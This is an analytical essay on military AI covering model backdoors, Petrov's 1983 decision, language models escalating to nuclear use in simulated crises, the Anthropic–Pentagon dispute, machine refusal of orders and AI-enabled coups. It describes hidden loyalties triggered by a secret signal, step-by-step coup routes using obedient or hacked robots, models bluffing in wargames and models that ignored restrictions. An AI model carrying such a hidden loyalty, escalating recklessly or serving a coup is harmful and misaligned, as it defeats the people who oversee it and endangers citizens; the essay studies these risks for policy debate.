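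Hackers may do worse by giving machines orders of their own. A machine that checks only a code would not notice, as a soldier might, that the voice on the radio was a stranger's or that an order to shell its own headquarters made no sense. Encryption makes the code very hard to steal, but it doesn't stop an insider who already has it.

Someone who helps train a model might also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it obeys its official commander until it receives a certain signal, then obeys someone else. Ordinary tests would miss this if none of them included the signal. Corrupting a model's training corrupts every copy, whereas a spy has to recruit soldiers one at a time, so a hidden loyalty could also be a route to a coup.

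### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from satellites watching for American missile launches. An alarm reported one launch, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov was supposed to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

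He had several reasons. He thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, ground radars had not picked up anything, and he distrusted the new warning system. He later said he had been far from certain.

A machine in Petrov's place would not necessarily have started a nuclear war, though many people conclude that it would have. Petrov couldn't launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. A program could also have used most of his reasons for doubting it. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000. Then about 99 alarms in 100 would be false, and a program that did this calculation would have been as sceptical as Petrov.

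But somebody would have had to estimate the false-alarm rate honestly, and the people who had built the system thought it worked. Petrov's most valuable contribution was to doubt the instrument, which is hard to program because designers can't list faults they don't know about.

Petrov's story is famous partly because he was right. An officer who dismissed a real attack would have failed at his most important duty, and armies can't rely on everyone to ignore procedure when it feels wrong. People also don't always question their machines, as the Patriot crews showed when they trusted software with a record of mistakes. The Soviet military reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep his log properly that night. A force that wants people like him has to teach them when to distrust their machines, and must not punish them for doing so.

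### Language models in simulated crises

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations of eight imaginary nations, with one language model controlling all eight in each. They tested five models, which are now very old. All five tended to escalate conflicts, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

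The models bluffed, and they reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but Payne found no sign that a taboo held the models back from using nuclear weapons. No model chose to withdraw or accommodate its opponent; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

The effect of deadlines may be the most worrying result for a commander. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 that had no time limit and lost all three that had one. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in the open-ended games, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A military that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would act in a crisis.

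There are good reasons not to treat these games as forecasts. Six games between two models is a tiny sample. The rules sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents, so some of the escalation came from the games' design. The models also played heads of state trying to win a game, which is very different from carrying out a president's orders.

Only models played in the tournament, so it cannot show that people would have been more careful. But Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models may have treated the crisis as fiction, which would be reassuring if models could reliably tell fiction from reality. Anthropic's experiment with the edited transcript, however, suggests that a clearer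 warning may not be enough.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a legal fight began over whether a military can rely on AI to follow orders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the events as an appeals court described them. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

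In January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic denied this, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

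On 28 February the United States went to war with Iran, reportedly using Claude to help suggest targets. Three days later, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in his department's systems a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump also ordered the rest of the government to stop using them.

The Pentagon's main argument was that Anthropic might interfere with its own product. Emil Michael, an under secretary, pointed out that the company could change Claude's safeguards and retrain it. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The questions made him wonder whether the company might "cause their software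 to stop working". Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

Anthropic sued under two laws, with conflicting results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

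Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch didn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

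Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that appeals over the two rulings could take years. Anthropic said it was considering its options.

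Anthropic and the Pentagon were both arguing about reliability. Anthropic thought Claude might make mistakes if it controlled weapons, and the Pentagon thought Claude might fail to work when soldiers needed it. Both fears could be justified, and events in 2026 gave some support to each. Anthropic's own October report describes models that did not respect restrictions, and the June shutdown showed that Claude can become unavailable within hours, though the government caused that shutdown.

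Leaders who replaced soldiers with machines would still depend on people. An army that uses a company's model needs fewer soldiers, but it depends on the few people who train the model. A government that built its own model would depend on its own engineers instead.

### Should machines be able to refuse?

In an August 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Arthur Holland Michel asked whether killer robots should be allowed to disobey orders. He argued that militaries must either show that they can build ethical robots that never refuse an order, or engineer a safe way for robots to refuse while keeping people in the loop.

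Current models can refuse orders, but not reliably. Claude Opus 5.5 always refused to cheat in Vaid's experiments, and the models in Anthropic's hacking incidents sometimes tried to stop. But the models in Payne's games kept playing when the options included nuclear war. Whether a model refuses seems to depend heavily on how someone presents the request, so a commander who wanted to commit a crime might only need to describe it as an exercise.

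Mistaken refusals could also outnumber correct ones. Suppose an army gives 100,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. A machine that catches 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful ones will refuse 90 unlawful orders and 999 lawful ones, so about eleven in twelve refusals will be mistakes. Enemies could cause more mistaken refusals by staging scenes that make a lawful attack look like a crime.

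An army could tolerate this if a refusal only meant that a second officer had to confirm the order, which would happen with about one order in 90. The delay would do little harm when the target is a building, but a ship's gun that waited for confirmation before firing at an incoming missile could get the crew killed. Refusal therefore makes more sense for planned attacks than for last-second defence.

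A second officer is little protection, however, if a criminal leader picks him. The machine would then have to be able to refuse orders from the whole chain of command, and someone would have to write the rules for which orders it rejects. Those rules don't restrain a leader who can change them, but if he can't, whoever wrote them has a veto over the army, which is close to what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic.

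## Does it matter politically that soldiers can refuse?

Even a dictator who ignores everyone else needs the consent of his armed forces, because soldiers may refuse to shoot protesters or may turn against him. According to the consent argument, this need has always restrained rulers, and an automated military would remove it.

### From gunpowder to drones

The novelist Daniel Suarez (2013) argued in his TEDGlobal talk, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, that weapons shape politics. In 1400, the few people who could afford armour and castles could dominate everyone else. Gunpowder made the number of soldiers matter more, so rulers had to rely on more of their subjects and began to share power with them. Suarez feared that autonomous weapons, by letting rulers fight with very few people, could reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy".

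This history is oversimplified. Most democracies are less than two centuries old, and mass armies also served Napoleon, Hitler and Stalin. But a ruler who needs a million soldiers must at least keep them fed, paid and reasonably loyal.

The 2013 online debate about drone support crews began with a post about this talk. Its writer added a point Suarez hadn't made, that soldiers, unlike drones, can revolt. Hitler had to persuade his soldiers to do the terrible things they did. She found it unthinkable that American soldiers would suddenly agree to help a tyrant murder his opponents, but a tyrant with combat drones wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

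The same concern came up in the 2026 dispute over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that soldiers are a check on authoritarians because they sometimes refuse to shoot protesters or begin a genocide, and sometimes arrest the leader who gave the order. The post doesn't estimate how often this happens, but it suggests that fear of it restrains strongmen.

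Alexander himself was less worried. He had backed Anthropic shortly before, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, but he cared more about mass surveillance and doubted that "killbots" would make things much worse than AI with access to every computer on the internet. That kind of AI is very dangerous, though, so the comparison isn't much reassurance about killbots.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, and Amodei acknowledged in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that they might one day be vital for national defence. More reliable AI would weaken that objection but strengthen the consent argument, because a robot that always obeys the president is more useful in a coup than one that makes mistakes.

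### How an AI-enabled coup might work

The most detailed version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI far beyond today's, which outperforms top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. They name three risk factors:

1. Singular loyalty. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly answer to them alone.
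2. Secret loyalty. Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, could build systems that appear to serve an institution but really serve him, and have each generation of AI pass the loyalty on to the next.
3. Exclusive access. A few executives or officials could have the use of much more capable AI than anyone else, and employ it to plan, persuade, hack or invent weapons.

Singular loyalty leads to a coup most directly. Pieced together from the report's scenarios, the route runs like this:

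1. Tension with a rival pushes a government to buy robot soldiers in a hurry.
2. The head of state, who is legally the commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders.
3. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority.
4. The army deploys the robots widely, though it still has many human soldiers.
5. The head of state orders the robots to seize the capital, using a legal justification that his AI advisers have written to get past any objections the robots might raise.
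6. The robots take the important buildings, and the rest of the army does not intervene.
7. If civil servants and workers go on strike, AI systems take over their jobs.

The report describes three other military routes. A developer could build a secret loyalty into the robots. A hacker could take control of the robots, which would be easier if most of them shared software. Or someone with factories full of robots could secretly build a private army, which would work even if the state's army had not automated at all.

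No country could do this today, since nobody has robots that could seize and hold a capital. The scenarios are illustrations rather than evidence, and a legislature that saw the danger could intervene at the second or third step. But Davidson says in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that programming military robots to follow the president's instructions might be completely legal under current American law.

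An army could also reach this point gradually. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains that armies demand obedience but leave subordinates a little room to question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. When one pilot directs several drones, the drones replace pilots who had that room. A lead drone may then direct the others, and further software may direct several lead drones. With each person removed, the chain of command loses some independent judgment, and an enemy or a plotter needs to corrupt or deceive fewer people.

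### Ten people and one order

Suppose an order succeeds only if ten people all carry it out, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the order has about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding (0.9¹⁰).

| People who must all comply | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

In its simplest form, the consent argument is that an order is more likely to be carried out when it depends on fewer people who could refuse. If machines that always obeyed replaced nine of the ten people, the chance would rise from 35 to 90 per cent.

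The table can't be right about real armies, however. It implies that an order needing 100 people would almost never succeed, but Rwanda's government found about 200,000 people to take part in a genocide.

The model leaves out the ruler's ability to replace people who refuse. An order that needs ten people succeeds 89 per cent of the time if the ruler has 12 to choose from, and 99.8 per cent of the time with 15.

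The model also treats each decision as independent, but people watch one another. At one extreme, all ten might make the same choice, with a 90 per cent chance that everyone complies and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does. Each person still complies with probability 0.9, but the order now succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a case in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. Suppose ten soldiers have thresholds for refusing of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses first. The soldier with threshold 1 sees this and refuses too, which is enough for the soldier with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have refused. But if the soldier with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first soldier would refuse, and the other nine would carry out the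 order.

The two groups are almost identical, so neither the ruler nor the protesters could predict what would happen by asking the soldiers how they felt. Replacing a single soldier with a machine can have the same effect. If the machine replaces the soldier with threshold 1, the refusals stop after the first. A ruler wouldn't know which soldier to replace, but every machine he adds might stop refusals from spreading, so automation could protect him long before it replaced every soldier.

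Soldiers' reluctance to fight their own comrades can also lead the rest of an army to stand aside during a coup. Davidson explains this on AXRP by summarising *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Most soldiers try to end up on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations to convince them that the coup has already won. Sometimes plotters gather the top generals, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefers the old government. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of an automated force could be enough too, if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

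### Beijing, 1989

On 18 May 1989, while students occupied Tiananmen Square, General Xu Qinxian received an order to bring his 38th Group Army into Beijing to enforce martial law. According to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), he said that history might judge anyone who carried out the order a criminal, and asked his superiors to find someone else.

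Xu's defiance was less complete than it later sounded. He passed the order on to his army by telephone. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, draws on a six-hour video of the trial that appeared online in November 2025. He writes that fellow officers persuaded Xu the next day to lead the army after all, and that Xu gave instructions for preparing it. According to the indictment, Xu never told his superiors that he would obey. His change of mind came too late anyway, because the leadership had decided the night before to remove him. A court sentenced him to five years in prison.

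His army went to Beijing without him, but on 20 May crowds stopped it from reaching the centre. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes another convoy, of 10,000 soldiers, that residents and students surrounded for three days. They brought the soldiers food and argued with them, even in the toilets. Commanders feared that the troops might waver and withdrew them.

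On the night of 3 June the army came back with orders to take the square "at any cost". Soldiers of the 38th were among those who fired on crowds. Estimates of civilian deaths range from hundreds to more than 1,000.

Xu was like the soldier with threshold 0, and the leadership tried hard to keep others from following him. It disconnected many of the telephones that senior officials used to talk to one another, assembled officers of the 38th to condemn their former commander, and mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 troops from across the country. On 3 June another commander, Xu Feng, kept his division in the suburbs and pretended that its radio had broken, according to one of his soldiers. This probably saved lives, but it gave nobody else an example to follow because he had disguised his refusal.

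The soldiers' reluctance delayed the government by two weeks and made it bring in an enormous force, but it did not prevent the massacre. Robots would probably have spared the government the delay, since nobody could have won them over with food and conversation. They might also have killed fewer people in some streets. A man who rode with the 38th said that nobody had told the soldiers around him to shoot into the crowd, and that they did it out of fear and rage.

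### Moscow and Cairo

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest. The next day they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, stood on a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced them. Thousands of people came to protect the building, and a few tank crews joined them.

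The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers saw the crowd, expected a bloodbath and refused to attack. Several army commanders stalled or secretly kept in touch with Yeltsin. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, and on 21 August the defence minister pulled the troops out.

This is a much better case for the consent argument, because the plotters had far more firepower than the people defending the parliament and couldn't get anyone to use it. Robots might well have taken the building. But the plotters were also indecisive, and nobody wanted to take responsibility for a written order to attack. Robots would not have solved that problem. The officers may also have exaggerated in their accounts how firmly they had refused, since they had every reason to do so once the coup had failed.

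The soldiers in Moscow may not have been any kinder than those in Beijing, but they had much more reason to think that others would refuse. It was unclear who was in charge in Moscow, and the evening news even showed Yeltsin on his tank. In Beijing, everyone knew that Deng Xiaoping was in charge, and the leadership replaced a wavering general overnight.

Mass protests against Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011, and he sent in the army three days later, when the police lost control of the streets. On 31 January the army announced, as an institution, that it would not use force against the people. Mubarak resigned on 11 February and the generals took over. An official inquiry found that at least 846 civilians had died, most of them killed by the police.

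The army may not have refused an order, since its chief, Field Marshal Tantawi, later testified that nobody had asked it to shoot. Perhaps Mubarak didn't ask because he expected a refusal. The generals also had their own interests, since they ran a business empire and disliked Mubarak's son, his likely successor. The ability to refuse also lets an army choose which rulers it will shoot for. In July 2013 the same army overthrew Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, and the next month security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters in a single day at one Cairo protest camp.

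### Defection and successful protests

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a country. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and the violent ones 26 per cent.

They think nonviolent campaigns do better largely because more people can join them, including friends and relatives of the police and soldiers. They counted only large-scale breakdowns in the security forces' obedience as defections, so one reluctant general would not qualify. By their estimate, such defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed.

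That number refers to odds. If 30 per cent of campaigns succeeded without defections, their odds of success would be three to seven. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives roughly 20 to one, or a 95 per cent chance of success with defections.

However, much of the correlation between defection and success may not be the effect of defection. If soldiers try to end up on the winning side, as Singh argues, many will defect because the government is already losing. A bankrupt or divided government is also more likely to lose both its soldiers and its power, even if neither loss causes the other. Nonviolent movements may also be more common under governments less willing to kill. In some cases, defection and success are practically the same event, as when an army tells a president to go.

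In Moscow the refusals came while the plotters still held the capital, which suggests they were more than a response to defeat. Many campaigns have also won without large defections, through strikes, boycotts or pressure from abroad. Robots would not directly remove those pressures, but a government that could safely shoot strikers might face fewer strikes.

### Obedient soldiers and rebellious soldiers

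Soldiers often obey terrible orders, as they did in Beijing, so there is reason to doubt that their consciences restrain rulers much. Rulers also choose soldiers who are unlikely to refuse. In 2011 Bahrain's Sunni monarchy put down a mostly Shia protest movement with security forces that included many Sunni recruits from abroad. A ruler with such forces would gain little extra obedience by replacing them with robots.

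But rulers wouldn't choose their soldiers so carefully if they thought obedience was guaranteed. Deng brought in troops from all over China, and Bahrain hired foreigners. Neither could be sure this would work, and it's impossible to count the rulers who considered a massacre and decided not to risk ordering one. Robots would make such precautions unnecessary, so they would make the most difference to rulers who can't trust their armies now.

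A better objection is that soldiers who can refuse a tyrant's orders can also overthrow a democracy. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A fragile democracy would gain from an army of machines that obeyed only lawful orders from the elected government, because its generals could no longer remove the president.

The gain depends on the machines obeying only lawful orders. If they simply obey the president, they protect him from being removed by anyone, not just by his generals. Established democracies have less to gain from protection against coups, because their soldiers hardly ever attempt them. According to Davidson, their greater danger is an elected leader who removes the checks on his power one by one, as in Venezuela, and an obedient army would help that leader more than it would help the voters.

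### Technicians, informers and strikers

The critic in the 2013 debate, who had pointed out that robots still need support crews, asked why drones would give a tyrant anything that rifles don't. Technicians can refuse to load drones, just as soldiers can refuse to shoot.

Technicians have less opportunity to refuse than soldiers do, even though there may be thousands of them. A mechanic who services a drone on Monday doesn't know that it will attack protesters on Thursday. A coup can be over in a day, so the new ruler may have won before the mechanics hear about it and stop work. A rifleman has to decide whether to fire with the protesters in front of him, and his comrades can see what he does. Technicians scattered across depots and factories can't easily see who else has refused, so refusals are less likely to spread.

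The objection is much stronger against a ruler who wants to stay in power for years. His drones need parts and repairs, and the specialists who maintain them are hard to replace. A strike by 50 of these specialists could do more damage than one by 5,000 riflemen. The consent argument is therefore more convincing about seizing power than about keeping it, unless machines can also do the specialists' work.

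Kyle Bogosian, the former artilleryman, made a broader objection in an online discussion. He argued that governments already outgun rebels and rarely lack firepower. They need information about who the rebels are, cooperation from local people and a reputation as the rightful government, and he thought autonomous weapons were terrible for all three. He added that police control protests mostly with nonlethal weapons and psychology. He accepted that an army of robots with human-level AI would free leaders from worrying about the loyalty of police and soldiers, but thought this too speculative to plan around.

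AI could supply some of the information, however, so a government would need fewer informers. Suarez warned that software could work out who leads a movement from the pattern of people's phone calls and messages, and that a government could then kill the leaders before the movement grew. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten notes that American agencies can legally buy personal data from companies, and that AI could search all of it and give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

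Legitimacy is harder to replace with AI than soldiers are. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after so many people stopped cooperating that it couldn't run the country. He expects that very powerful AI could do the work of uncooperative citizens, but this would mean automating most of an economy as well as an army. Until then, a ruler with obedient robots could clear the streets and would be harder to overthrow than Ghana's generals, but he might still have nobody to collect the taxes or run the power stations.

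### Could the machines act as one?

Coups are hard for people because plotters must trust one another, keep secrets and act at the same moment. A large population of AI systems might have the same difficulties, though people who imagine a robot coup tend to treat millions of systems as a single agent.

Copies of the same model wouldn't have to win one another's trust, though. A developer can give a million of them the same instructions in a single update, which is impossible with human soldiers. The objection is much stronger if the systems come from different companies or answer to different commanders, because a plotter might then control only part of the force.

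Part of an automated force might be enough to carry out a coup, as Davidson argues, if the rest did nothing. If the rest had orders to resist, the result could be worse than an ordinary failed coup. Soldiers on opposite sides usually avoid shooting at one another, so coups often end with little bloodshed. Machines would have no such reluctance unless someone built it in, and two automated forces with conflicting orders might fight a battle in the capital.

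### Machines that refuse and leaders who share control

One safeguard is to build machines that refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, calls the treatment of conscientious objection the document's most striking feature. But the constitution might not fully apply to a military model. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* page says the document covers general-access models, and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

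If a million robots share a rule against attacking parliament, they will all refuse, without having to see anyone else refuse first. That would be a stronger check than human soldiers have ever provided. But the check would fail in every robot at once if the leader changed the rule or found a legal argument that got around it.

Forethought suggests a simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic revolt. A machine could follow this rule without judging who was right in a constitutional crisis, but it would still have to tell citizens from foreign invaders, and a leader could describe protesters as foreign agents.

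The other main safeguard is to divide control. Forethought proposes that many officers each command a small group of machines, or that large groups need approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Several suppliers should build the machines, using AI from different companies, and people should have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

How well this works depends on whether the officials decide independently. If each of three officials has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unlawful attack, and their decisions are independent, all three will approve it less than 1 per cent of the time. If the president picked all three for their loyalty, three approvals might be no safer than one.

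Torges compares the problem with the control of nuclear weapons, which also lets a few people command enormous force. He expects commanders to welcome codes that prove an order is genuine and barriers that keep a hacker from reaching the whole force, because these protect their own control. Commanders are likely to resist rules that require a second person's consent or let machines refuse unlawful orders, but such rules usually need their agreement.

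US rules written specifically for autonomous weapons are mostly Pentagon policy, as the guest writers on Astral Codex Ten point out, and the Pentagon can change them whenever it likes. Congress could put stricter rules into law. That would be easier before the military buys large numbers of these weapons, since afterwards the president Congress wanted to restrain might already command an army that couldn't refuse his orders.

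## Would wars be more likely if no soldiers were at risk?

Soldiers can restrain a government even if they obey every order, because their deaths hurt it politically. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia, and within days President Clinton announced that American forces would leave the country. If the 18 had been robots, he would have faced much less pressure to withdraw.

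Many critics of autonomous weapons generalise from cases like this. They argue that governments, or at least elected ones, avoid some wars because they expect voters to turn against them when soldiers die, and that they would use force more often if they risked losing only machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes human losses as a political barrier to war. In *Killer Drones* (2012), Sauer and Schörnig argued that the interests and norms that supposedly make democracies peaceful also attract them to unmanned weapons, which may make them more prone to war.

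Casualties restrain some governments much less than others. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine even though hundreds of thousands of its soldiers have been killed or wounded since 2022. Fear of casualties can also stop governments from protecting people. When Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers at the start of the 1994 genocide, Belgium pulled out the rest of its contingent within two weeks. It might have stayed if only robots had been at risk.

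People who worry about this often run together three claims:

1. Leaders will start more conflicts.
2. Conflicts will be more likely to escalate.
3. More people will die in total.

Any of these could be true without the others. If conflicts became 50 per cent more common but each killed half as many people, total deaths would fall by a quarter.

### Do people support more wars when drones fight them?

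In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones make Americans more willing to use force. They recruited over 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its purpose was to fight terrorists, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killings or save a government from its armed opponents. That made 12 versions of the story, each read by about 300 people.

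Readers approved of drone attacks more than ground attacks for all four purposes, and more than attacks by piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as support differed between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but probably wouldn't make an unpopular war popular.

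Even this may overstate the effect, because people told that the government has chosen drones may infer something about the conflict, such as that ground troops would be in unusual danger. When other researchers later repeated the experiment but told people that the weather had determined the choice, support was no higher for drones than for ground troops.

Respondents in experiments on autonomous weapons have been almost entirely American, and the targets have often been terrorists, which may inflate approval, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026). For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that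 destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous defence system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

Dislike of autonomous killing might therefore replace some of the restraint that casualties now provide, but probably not much of it. The best predictor of support for military AI was belief that AI benefits society, so people may object less as they come to value AI in everyday life. The survey also asked about weapons rather than wars, and someone could approve of the defence system but oppose every war in which a government might use it.

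There is less evidence about the leaders who start wars than about voters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* refers to studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems, but no country has yet had an automated army. The nearest real cases involve aircraft and remotely operated drones. During the 2011 air war in Libya, American law gave President Obama 60 days to obtain approval from Congress. His administration argued that the limit did not apply, partly because no American ground troops were fighting and there was little risk of American casualties. The United States also spent years killing suspected militants in Pakistan with drones, and it would probably not have sent in infantry as often.

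These cases suggest that leaders use small amounts of force more freely when they can do so without risking soldiers. The cases are weaker evidence about large wars, in which a leader can also lose money, trade, territory and allies.

### What happens when someone shoots down a drone?

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied what officers do after a loss. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after Katunia, a fictional country, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

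None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike in retaliation, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones that had lost a crew is 1 in 35.

The discussions also differed in tone. A player on one drone team joked about sending Katunia a bill, and the team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off."

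Lin-Greenberg then put a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an air strike. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

Some real governments have behaved the same way. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone that cost $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

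The wargames tested only a single loss, with American players and no live opponent. An enemy who expects no retaliation may shoot down more drones, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame, and repeated losses might eventually provoke a strike even though the first did not. Robots can also do things much harder to forgive than shooting down a drone. If they seize a town, its government will not care that the invader risked no soldiers. Machines that return fire within seconds might also not leave anyone 30 minutes to think.

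Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, reports on a talk in which Lin-Greenberg said that leaders who risk only machines may start more confrontations, but that each one is less likely to grow into a war. He expects conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense.

### Are threats less convincing when nobody is at risk?

A government that wants to warn an enemy may prefer to put its own people in danger. Lin-Greenberg also let players choose between a crewed B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft. According to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), players sometimes chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both.

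During the Cold War, the few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that their deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. A garrison of robots might fight better, but an attacker could more easily believe that the United States would accept the loss. Countries that replaced their soldiers abroad with machines might therefore find it harder to protect their allies, unless they kept some people there.

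*Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) finds a similar problem with ending wars. Enemies often fight because they disagree about who would win and how much each would endure, and they can make peace once the fighting has settled this. A battle between robots shows whose robots are better, but reveals much less about how much either side is willing to suffer, unless the machines are very expensive compared with what is at stake. Gartzke expects fighting to be more frequent and less decisive when each side loses less by it. Two governments might then fight over the same border for years because neither lost enough to give it up.

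### Would the argument also condemn body armour?

Bogosian calls the argument from casualties "a little bit gross" because it implies that soldiers like him should die to influence politicians. It also seems to be an argument against body armour and medics. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) defends the principle behind his objection, that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary danger and so ought to use a machine if it can do the job as well.

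One reader of Bogosian's essay preferred a comparison with the Cold War agreement to limit defences against nuclear missiles. Each superpower left its citizens exposed because it thought war was less likely if both sides were vulnerable. This is a good reply because it shows that refusing a form of protection can be reasonable when an enemy refuses it too. Body armour also only reduces deaths, so a leader who sends soldiers to war wearing it still has to expect some of them to die.

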